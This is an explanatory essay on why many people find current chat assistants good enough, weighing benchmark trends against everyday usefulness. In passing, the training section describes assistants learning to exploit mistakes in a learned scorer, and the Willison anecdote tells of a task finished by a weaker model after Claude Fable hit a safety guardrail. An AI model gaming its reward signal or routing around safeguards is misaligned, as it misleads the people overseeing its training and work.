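# Has AI Progress Levelled Off for Everyday Use? Why Many People Find Current Chat Assistants Good Enough

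## What the claim says and where it came from

A chat assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers typed or spoken requests in conversation. Each one runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to produce replies. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. CTV News reported that the company had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and passed one billion active users later in the year, somewhat behind its own schedule. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users for September, and according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, an OpenAI product lead gave the same figure for ChatGPT itself in November. Everyday use means the general public's ordinary requests for advice, information, explanations, and help with drafting or editing text.

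Developers judge a model by its capability, meaning what it can do when tested, whether or not any user asks for it. They usually measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for scoring and comparing models. The most capable models available at a given time are called frontier models. Many of these are now reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so take longer and cost more to run. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Far fewer people use agents than chat. *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 三易生活, reports OpenAI's September figures of over 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and over 35 million for its agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex. That is about three agent users for every hundred ChatGPT users.

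Most assistants have a free tier and paid subscriptions with stronger models and higher limits. When OpenAI announced more than 900 million weekly users early in 2026, it had just over 50 million subscribers, or roughly one for every eighteen users. According to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 赛博禅心, the company used its September event to add a $500 plan with 25 times the usage allowance of its Plus subscription, and to open Dots, an always-on personal agent, to Pro and Business Premium customers. Someone who has only used the free tier may therefore be judging the progress of AI by a model some way behind the frontier.

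### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that AI has levelled off may mean that capability has stopped rising, so that new models can do little in tests that last year's could not. They may mean that capability is still rising but users do not notice. Or they may mean that ordinary requests to chat assistants are at or near saturation, the point past which more capability adds little usefulness (the benefit a person gets from the requests they make). Whether AI progress has levelled off for everyday use is a question about saturation.

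Chat assistants can level off for everyday use even while models' capabilities rise steeply. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Raffel (2026) notes that models can now settle some of the conjectures left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but doubts that anyone needs this ability to get a taco recipe.

Saturation is harder to distinguish from unnoticed progress, because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of the other. People can benefit from an improvement without noticing it. If a new model makes fewer mistakes about which medicines shouldn't be taken together, it is more useful to people who couldn't spot the old mistakes, but those people will report no difference. People can also notice a change, such as a new tone of voice, and gain nothing from it. So when users say they see no improvement, that is direct evidence about what they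 notice but only weak evidence about usefulness.

Saturation also depends on what people ask for. A model can be more than good enough for a thank-you letter but fall short on a tax return, so a person who starts asking for harder things can find that the same model is no longer enough. Much of the disagreement is about whether everyday requests will stay as they are.

### August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, judged it clearly better than the company's earlier models at coding, creative writing and other tasks, and found that it seemed to invent fewer facts. But in *My dinner with Altman*, he described the reaction to the launch as the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Much of the anger had little to do with the new model's ability and came from people attached to GPT-4o,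 an older model that OpenAI withdrew at the same time. Reviewers, by contrast, were disappointed because many of them had expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, turned that disappointment into an argument. In his New Yorker essay *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, which he also summarised on his own site, he asked whether the AI then in use was about as good as it would get for a while. He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 owed their gains to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast quantity of text. Each was larger than its predecessor and learned from more text. Some time after GPT-4, he wrote, this approach began to bring smaller and smaller gains. From the autumn of 2024 companies turned instead to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. He compared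 pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. The resulting models, such as o1 and o3-mini, scored higher on specific benchmarks but did not bring the broad practical leaps of earlier years. In a radio interview carried by NSPR (2025), he went further, saying that making models bigger and training them longer "has stopped working across the board".

Newport's essay was mainly about capability, and the large rise in benchmark scores since GPT-5 counts against his argument. One step in it was weak even in 2025. If pretraining had slowed, capability could still keep improving, because companies had just found a second way to raise it, and Newport himself described the gains they were getting from it.

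In the essay, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, told Newport that he did not hear many companies call the models of 2025 "a lot more useful to them than 2024 models", even though the newer ones did better on benchmarks. This is close to the saturation claim, but Marcus was talking about companies, whose needs are often more demanding than those of someone asking for a recipe, and he was giving an impression from conversations, not a count. A company can also fail to benefit for reasons unrelated to saturation, such as not having worked out how to use what it bought.

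OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, popularised the claim on 14 August, a week after GPT-5's launch, at an on-the-record dinner with ten reporters in San Francisco. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) gives the fullest version of his remarks. Altman rejected the suggestion that GPT-5 showed progress hitting a wall, saying that models were "still getting better at a rapid rate". But he added that they had "already saturated the chat use case", that they were not going to get much better, and that "the Turing test has passed". CNBC's *Sam Altman on GPT-6* (2025) also quotes him as saying that maybe they would get worse.

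Read together, Altman's sentences are about chat. He cannot have meant that models in general would not get much better, because he had just said they were improving rapidly. In the same conversation he mentioned scientists who had told OpenAI that they could at last do real research with GPT-5. His distinction between chat and models in general is more convincing than his reason for thinking chat had little room left to improve. In the Turing test, a person tries to tell a machine from a human being by conversing with it. A model that passes cannot seem much more human, but it can still give bad advice, for example about a lease.

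Reports often explain the remark as a contrast between chat and agents. Altman, as quoted, separated chat from the other things models do but did not mention agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6* makes the contrast explicit, taking him to mean that OpenAI was betting on systems that perform complex tasks over long periods and that such systems are not necessarily better at small talk. This reading is sensible, and it would explain his odd aside about models getting worse. In December, Altman drew a similar line between kinds of customer. *I Spoke With Sam Altman* (Kantrowitz, 2025) reports that he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that consumers' main wish was "not more IQ" but that enterprises still wanted more. For companies, this is evidence against Marcus's view, though they could want a stronger model without getting more out of it.

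Altman still thought ChatGPT could improve. At the August dinner he said that people wanted an assistant that remembers their preferences and routines, and he returned to the idea in December. A product can therefore become more useful even after its model is good enough for conversation. Altman also had motives. He was a week into a bad launch and looking for a better story to tell, which is how Tangermann interpreted his talk of the next model in *After Disastrous GPT-5, Sam Altman Pivots to Hyping Up GPT-6*. But he also sells chat subscriptions, so he had little to gain by telling the press that chat has no room to improve. His claim about chat was an executive's judgement, and he cited no measurement for it.

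Within a month of the dinner, Altman's statement that rapid progress had stopped mattering for one use was being treated as evidence that progress was stopping. Crouse (2025), in *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6*, wrote that Altman had acknowledged a possible plateau in chatbot capability, under a subheading that called the whole AI industry "saturated". Brian Basgen, a college technology executive, went further in EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?*, where he treated the remark as a possible sign that language models as such were nearing their limits. Tangermann presented Marcus's sentence and Altman's together as though they made the same point about a plateau.

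### "Good enough" in 2026

By mid-2026, hardly anyone could still base the claim on disappointing frontier models. Writers instead argued that the frontier had become so advanced and expensive that most people could do without it. In May, Fast Company Middle East's *The era of 'good enough' AI has arrived* described companies raising prices and limiting usage while cheaper models, many of them Chinese, became good enough for everyone but heavy users. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, said that nobody needs "Nobel scientist intelligence to appeal a parking ticket". He also compared the best models to an 8K television that viewers can barely tell from a 4K one. The parking ticket example implies that a smarter model would not improve the result, while the television example implies that it would, but that users would barely notice.

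M. G. Siegler, a technology writer, argued in June that people had always been able to fall back on less capable models and that price now gave them a reason to. In *The AI Overkill Era* (Siegler, 2026), he called Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 "undoubtedly overkill" for many regular tasks. He expected most people to be content with a single prompt box, like the one in Apple's rebuilt Siri, that sends easy requests to a model on the phone and hard ones to the cloud. He made an exception for agents and coding but thought the general public would not take these up soon.

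The companies have lent the argument some support. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it recommended that users start with another model, Opus 5.5, for most coding and knowledge tasks. *You Probably Don't Need the Newest AI Model* (Alamo, 2026) compares the price of Fable's output, $40 per million tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text), with the 50 cents charged for Meta's small Muse Ember, which is 80 times cheaper. Anthropic's advice is weak evidence for saturation, though, because it steered people doing professional work from the company's top model to its next strongest, which reveals little about whether a small model would be good enough.

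Raffel made the most considered version of the argument, using an analogy from aviation. In the 1960s, after years of steadily faster aircraft, Boeing put its main effort into a supersonic airliner and treated the 747 as a secondary project. Airliners today still resemble the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the cost and the noise. Raffel cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training frontier models rises about fivefold a year, while the computing power needed to reach any fixed level of performance halves roughly every eight months. He concludes that shrinking good-enough models may be wiser than building larger ones. The analogy holds only if the job stays the same. Passengers in 2026 want to get across the ocean, as they did in 1970, but a model that can act as an agent is meant to do something that a chat assistant could not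 do at all.

Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, objects that "good enough" leaves out reliability, where further capability still helps. He told Fast Company that a cheap model that needs six attempts to get an answer right is poor value, since almost every user would pay $20 a month to be nearly sure of a correct response the first time. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, disputes the idea that people know how hard their requests are. In *Just pick the smarter model*, Goedecke (2026) observes that a problem usually hides others, so a model just able to solve the one a person describes will miss the ones that matter more. He adds that a model at five times the price is cheaper overall if it uses a tenth of the tokens. His examples come from software, and the saving means little to someone on a flat subscription or the free tier. The point about hidden problems applies better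 to everyday use, for instance to a tenant who asks for help with an angry letter but really needs to know about a deadline. Even Azhar expects people to form habits around good-enough models that eventually create demand only frontier models can meet, so he considers saturation real but temporary.

By late 2026, people explaining why so many users see little change fall into four main camps. The first, which includes Altman and Raffel, holds that chat is saturated and that the remaining gains lie elsewhere. The second holds that the models have capability that people don't use, a gap OpenAI calls the capability overhang, and that better habits or better design would let people benefit from it. The third holds that the products give people too little reason to use them. One reader, commenting under Newport's *Who Asked For This?*, wrote that reading emails and filling in a calendar was not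 the task that overwhelmed them, but that an agent able to have dinner ready each night would be different. The fourth thinks "good enough" is too generous, because the models still fail too often for people to rely on them. Matteo Wong made that case in The Atlantic in 2025, in a passage quoted in a Bucknell University post, by comparing the models to a car that occasionally accelerates when the driver brakes.

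## Whether capability itself has levelled off, and for which tasks

These explanations are only needed if the models have kept improving, which Newport doubted in August 2025. The best version of his claim is that companies were training their models to do well on particular tests, so scores could rise without any improvement in general ability. Evidence against this would include scores that kept rising steeply on hard tests, and gains in work that nobody had designed as a test.

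### Measurements since GPT-5

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, a month before GPT-5 came out, the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to tell them apart. Epoch had revised the tier by then, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but a revision cannot explain such a large difference.

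Percentages on a mathematics test are hard to translate into work done. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures difficulty in time. It gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine-learning research, and measures or estimates how long each one takes a human expert. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of under four minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out later in 2025. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, every 131 days counting only models since 2023, and every 89 days counting only those since 2024. The pace therefore picked up during the period when Newport thought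 the gains were shrinking.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about eleven times GPT-5's 214 minutes, but the multiple is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two estimates.

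These figures have wide margins of error. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 117 to 480 minutes, and for most of the tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, it had estimated rather than timed how long people would need. *How to game the METR plot* makes the sharper criticism that most of the tasks in the range that mattered were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning jobs, which companies deliberately train their models to do. That range had only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. A long horizon in software may therefore not carry over to, say, giving advice about a pension. The criticism doesn't show that capability stopped rising, though, because successfully training a model to do a kind of work is one way of raising its capability.

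The other recent estimate comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Progress on that index had sped up 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of doing the analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving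 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Still, every estimate in the range is above one, and a plateau would need a figure well below one.

Some of this progress is in models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. The case for a general acceleration depends on models that Anthropic had not released. A subscriber who noticed no acceleration in 2026 might have been right about the models on sale.

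The most serious challenge to the steep trend lines comes from companies' own records of everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, describes how agents perform on tasks done by the company's researchers. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of a finished model. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such records with forecasters' extrapolations from METR's chart. For 1 September, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out at about twelve minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October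 than the extrapolations predicted.

Naam argues against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and his data support that argument better than they support Newport's. OpenAI's internal horizon did grow over those four months, and the 26.7 hours is a projection from an index, not a METR measurement. Still, his comparison makes it hard to assume that a benchmark horizon will carry over to ordinary work, where instructions are vague and nobody has written a test for success. The 80% success requirement matters too, because people who use an assistant for something they can't check themselves need it to be right nearly every time.

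### What forecasters expected

Newport and Marcus gave few numbers in August 2025, so nobody can score their claims as precisely as a forecaster's. Others made numerical forecasts around that time. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of such forecasts, including his own, which he made after joining a forecasting panel in August 2025.

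| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd, more bullish than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd, well above the average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
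| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd reckons that allowing six to eighteen months for what they promised within six would have produced good forecasts. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could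 take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this kind of progress, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd's review is biased towards forecasts that were too low, which he doesn't discuss. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high, so most of the questions with a clear answer were ones on which people had been too cautious. This helps to explain why the misses all seem to be in the same direction, but not why one was as large as 32% against 94%. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, also underestimated progress, despite having better information. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that the software forecasts she had made on 14 January 2026 already felt much too conservative a month later.

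The cautious forecasters were right about AI's economic effects. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. People who judged AI in 2025 by how much it would change an ordinary week were therefore more accurate than those who judged it by test scores.

### Karpathy's two groups

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who was on OpenAI's founding team and later ran AI at Tesla, posted on X about why people disagree so sharply over what AI can do (summarised in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*). One group, he argued, had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the past year and based their opinion on it. They share clips of its voice mode fumbling simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash, but they are judging old or neglected models. The other group pays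 for the strongest agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and uses them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They had seen models restructure an entire codebase in an hour, or find and exploit security holes, and were alarmed or thrilled as a result. Karpathy thought both groups were describing something real and talking past each other.

Press accounts often left out the second half of Karpathy's argument. Axios' *The three realities of AI* describes doubters as people who aren't using AI's full capabilities, which suggests that a better subscription would change their minds. That is doubtful if, as Karpathy wrote, even someone paying $200 a month would find the most dramatic gains in technical work rather than in search, writing and advice. He explained that technical work is easier to train for and brings in the most money, so companies put most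 of their people on it.

People can see little progress both because they lack access to stronger models and because their everyday requests gain little from them. If access were the only reason, moving to a stronger model would resolve most of the disappointment with chat assistants. The second reason implies that a person who upgrades but keeps asking for recipes and birthday messages will notice little difference. Both reasons apply to a free user asking everyday questions.

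### Why training favours what a program can check

The technical reason is how companies now use reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The AI company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a version called GRPO, which is simple enough to illustrate with small numbers.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a programming problem that comes with automatic tests. Each solution scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If three pass, the average score is 3/8, or 0.375, so each passing solution is 0.625 above the average and each failing one is 0.375 below it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the word fragments in the passing solutions more probable and those in the failing ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. (GRPO also rescales the differences, but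 this doesn't change their signs.) The process then repeats with another problem. If all eight solutions pass, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Trainers therefore need many problems that the model sometimes gets right and a quick, cheap and correct way to mark the answers, and code and mathematics provide both.

A model can also write eight drafts of a condolence letter, but no program can mark them. The company can pay people to choose between drafts, but this is slow and people disagree. Or it can train a second model to predict which drafts people would choose and use the predictions as scores, but then the assistant learns to write whatever the second model scores highly, including drafts it scores highly by mistake. Advice is also hard to score because nobody knows for months whether, for example, a suggestion about how to ask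 for a pay rise was any good. Karpathy had argued in an earlier essay that the easier it is to check the result of a job, the more readily AI can take the job over. In the summer of 2025 there were rumours that OpenAI had a universal verifier, which could score work in any field, but The Decoder noted in April 2026 that nothing of the kind had shipped.

Chat assistants will probably improve unevenly at everyday tasks. Training can improve the things a program can check, such as whether a reply stays under 200 words or gives the right date for a battle. A program can't easily check whether a reply was tactful or should have asked the user a question first.

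Todd's December essay, *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), argues that the conclusion people often draw from all this confuses being worse at something with improving slowly. One of his examples is a benchmark in which models try to match experts' quality scores for more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models have improved steadily on it for three years, and the trend would bring them level with the experts in the first half of 2028. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both results can be true, since Todd is describing how fast models are improving and METR how good they are now. Todd thinks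 models are a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, because the usual techniques still work there but take longer.

Most of his evidence comes from skilled professional work. On a set of realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. That improvement would matter to a tenant with a lease dispute if it carried over to free chat. He also notes that AI-written books now bring in about a tenth of book revenue, but this is better evidence that they are cheap to produce than that their prose has improved. He concedes that creative writing may be improving more slowly than most things, which weakens his case as a general rebuttal of Karpathy, since writing is one of the main things people ask chat assistants to do.

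### Writing, clocks and other ordinary abilities

In one well-documented case, an everyday ability got worse while technical scores rose. In January 2026 Altman told developers that OpenAI had "just screwed that up", referring to the writing of GPT-5.2, then its newest model. According to Wilkins in *Sam Altman Says Oops*, he explained that the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering and had limited capacity for anything else. He hoped that later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5, which was then almost a year old. Mehul Gupta, a data scientist who reviewed GPT-5.2, also complained of a flatter tone, poorer translation and contradictions when the model read contracts, though this is only one reviewer's experience.

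ChatGPT had stopped getting better at writing letters that winter. Altman attributed this to a choice about priorities, which could be reversed, and Karpathy made the same argument a few months later. According to Todd, people's ratings of the leading models' creative writing in side-by-side comparisons have since risen, apart from a dip with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. So writing has improved with setbacks, which is a different pattern from the one in mathematics.

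The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, shows how uneven AI ability is. A Google model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people. Agents' success rate on a set of ordinary computer tasks rose from about 12% to 66.3%, so they still failed about one in three. On tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, models scored between 60% and 90%.

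The report came out in spring 2026, and its data stop in March, when Claude Opus 4.6 was the leading model on Arena, a site where people vote between answers. Several generations have followed, so the clock score and the failure rate for agents describe models that few people would now call the frontier. OpenAI's November figures for its own agents show that the unevenness has lasted. Stanford HAI also found that fewer than 25 points on Arena separated the top four companies' models, down from about 97 a year earlier. The smaller gap means that the companies had drawn level with one another, which can happen while all of them improve, though people sometimes read it as a plateau. It would also explain why someone who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini notices little difference.

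Everyday chat has no equivalent of METR's chart. FrontierMath covers mathematics, METR's horizons cover mostly software and research, and METR warned that the index behind its Anthropic estimate may not reflect broader, less well-defined work. None of these measures how often an assistant gets a medicine dose wrong, misses an instruction in a long request or writes a letter that its sender has to redo. Benchmarks also contain errors. One review cited by Stanford HAI found that the share of invalid questions in nine widely used tests ranged from 2% to 42%. A good series on everyday chat would have to give each new model the same ordinary requests, on both free and paid tiers, and have competent people mark the answers. This is slow and expensive, as is training on such requests, because no program can do the marking. Without such a series, people who think chat has improved since 2025 and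 people who think it hasn't are both relying largely on impressions, such as Newton's that GPT-5 invented fewer facts.

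## Why usefulness could level off before capability does

If most everyday requests are easy, models could improve steeply while most people gain little from the improvement.

### Adding up a person's requests

A model's usefulness to someone is the sum, over everything they ask, of what a good answer is worth multiplied by the chance of getting one:

U(c) = n₁·v₁·p(c, d₁) + n₂·v₂·p(c, d₂) + n₃·v₃·p(c, d₃) + …

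U(c) is the average usefulness per request of a model with capability c. Each term covers one kind of request. For the first kind, n₁ is its share of the person's requests, v₁ is the value of a good answer, d₁ is the difficulty, and p(c, d₁) is the chance that the model succeeds. The other terms work the same way.

The chance of success needs a definite form before anyone can calculate with it. Test designers often use this curve to relate a pupil's ability to the difficulty of a question:

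p(c, d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c − d)))

Here exp is the exponential function. A model succeeds half the time when its capability equals the request's difficulty, about 95% of the time when its capability is three points higher, and about 5% of the time when it is three points lower.

As a made-up example, suppose 80% of someone's requests are easy (d = 0), such as a recipe or a thank-you note. Another 15% are moderately hard (d = 3), such as comparing two insurance policies, and 5% are hard (d = 6), such as getting a deposit back from an unwilling landlord. A good answer is worth 1 for an easy request, 5 for a moderately hard one and 50 for a hard one.

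| Capability | Success on easy requests | Success on middling requests | Success on hard requests | Share of all requests handled | Share of possible value captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 50% | 5% | 0.2% | 41% | 11% |
| c = 3 | 95% | 50% | 5% | 84% | 31% |
| c = 6 | 99.8% | 95% | 50% | 97% | 68% |
| c = 9 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 95% | 99.7% | 97% |

Each model is three points more capable than the one before. On hard requests, they go from almost no successes to nearly all. Across all requests, the success rate has almost stopped rising by c = 6, and the last model adds only three percentage points. That last step adds 29 points when requests are weighted by value, so the same models look saturated by number of requests but not by value.

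People probably judge an assistant mostly by the requests they make often. If this person makes ten requests a week, the model at c = 6 fails them about once every three weeks, and the model at c = 9 about once every eight months. Someone would take a long time to notice that difference and might attribute it to luck.

The gap between the last two columns comes largely from the assumption that hard requests are worth 50. If they were worth 5, like the middling ones, the model at c = 6 would capture 91% of the possible value. So two people can agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about saturation, because they differ on how much hard requests are worth or how often people make them.

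For some requests, answers can also only get so good, however capable the model. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress* (2025), gives the example of asking for the meaning of life, which he considers too loosely specified a question. He divides AI's work into questions that the best models already answer almost perfectly and very hard problems, such as those in the biosciences. He expects steady progress on the hard problems but thinks it will take years to reach daily life, citing slow clinical trials and drug approvals. He predicted that people would complain that AI was failing them and would mostly be wrong. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* similarly notes that models have improved greatly on graduate-level science questions, which most people never ask.

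Both accounts explain why a person might not notice progress in biology. They apply less well to requests such as the dispute over a deposit, which are neither trivial nor scientific. Ordinary people have such problems, and a better answer would help them immediately, without a clinical trial. Whether everyday chat is saturated depends mainly on requests like these.

### Raffel's question about cost

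Raffel asks whether further improvement is worth its price. He took his comparison with the 747 from Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, which explains in more detail why faster airliners lost out. Supersonic flight worked technically, and Concorde carried passengers for 25 years. But each increase in speed cost more than the last, and very few passengers needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six.

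Raffel sees the same elements in language models. If training costs keep rising fivefold a year, a frontier model will cost 25 times as much to train in two years. He puts OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion, based on leaked financial documents, and counts energy use as a further cost. He also finds it hard to imagine more capability bringing groundbreaking benefits in areas where models are already quite helpful. His taco recipe is an easy request of this kind. In the illustrative table, a model at c = 3 already gets such requests right 95% of the time, so later models can add at most five percentage points.

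Real models show similar diminishing returns on easier tests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of research on agents, compares two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The larger one took about 4.4 times as much computing to train but scored only 2.6 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 1.7 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to the survey, scaling still works but brings smaller and narrower gains once models are already accurate on common tests. The gains are small partly because a model that gets most questions right can improve its score only a little. The Llama figures are therefore good evidence only about easy questions, and scores on harder tests such as FrontierMath have risen steeply.

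Raffel also suspects that extra capability mostly allows people to be lazy. His example comes from *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison noticed a stray scrollbar in one of his programs, gave Claude Fable 5 a screenshot and a one-line request, and walked away from his computer. Fable opened several browsers, built test pages, worked out its own way of taking screenshots and wrote a small web server to collect measurements. It then hit a safety guardrail, and a weaker model, Opus, finished the job. The fix was two lines long, and Willison's software estimated that the session would have cost about $12 at full price.

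Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done this better. He may be right about the cost, but someone would have had to build the tools. Willison could have built them himself, but most people who use chat assistants could not. For them, a large part of a stronger model's value is that they can make a vague request and leave it to work. But a company could build the tools once for all its users, which would remove much of this advantage.

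Raffel leans towards shrinking good-enough models because he suspects that "big enough" is much smaller than the current frontier. He points to reports that recent open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, approach the usefulness of late-2025 frontier models as coding agents when people set them up well. Some of them run on modest consumer hardware. He also mentions a recent computer worm that apparently relied on a mediocre model surrounded by sophisticated software, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that reaching a fixed level of performance takes about an eighth as much computing after two years.

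His evidence is strongest for coding and hacking, where the surrounding software can often check whether the model succeeded and let it try again. It is harder to build such a check for advice on a family quarrel. A small model might still be good enough for that, but success in programming doesn't establish that it is. Researchers would need to measure how much of everyday use smaller models can cover.

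### Products that outrun their customers

The business scholar Clayton Christensen described the same pattern in an older industry in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). He collected the specifications of every disk drive introduced between 1975 and 1994 and compared their capacity with what computer buyers wanted. The drive capacity of the typical desktop computer grew by about 25% a year, while that of new 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50%. If the two start out equal and grow at these rates, then after ten years a new drive holds about six times as much as the typical buyer wants. Christensen calls this "performance oversupply" (chapter 9).

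Oversupply changes what people choose a product for. In 1981 a typical 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes, against 60 for an 8-inch drive, and it was slower and cost four times as much per megabyte. Makers of minicomputers, the mid-sized machines of the time, did not want it. But it was lighter, smaller and cheaper per drive, which suited the new desktop computers. As its capacity grew, it became good enough for the minicomputer makers too, and most of the leading makers of 8-inch drives did not survive the change. *Identifying Overshot Customers*, an extract from a later guide to applying the theory, explains that once products overshoot what customers need, rivals can compete on qualities that companies had ignored, such as convenience.

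For chat assistants, this would mean people start choosing based on price, speed, memory of their preferences or how well the assistant works with their phone. Altman's remarks about what consumers want are consistent with this. Christensen also explains why companies don't do as Raffel would like and stop. Their best customers keep asking for more performance and pay well for it, so investing in the low end looks like a bad decision. Developers that earn much of their money from programmers and large companies are in a similar position.

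In this theory, a product can be good enough for some customers but not for others. In *The Job your Product Does* (2011), a talk to software companies, Christensen recalled that typists in the 1980s often had to stop and wait for the processor to catch up. By the time Intel sold a 3-gigahertz chip, it was far faster than most people could use, but a few still needed more. He argued that every market has demanding customers who are never satisfied and others with simple problems, whom a company can easily give more than they need. A student writing a thesis and someone who asks a chat assistant only for recipes could therefore disagree about whether the newest model matters and both be right. In *Disruptive Innovation*, Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) argue that cheaper rivals can enter at the bottom of the market, where the gap between what people need and what companies provide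 is widest.

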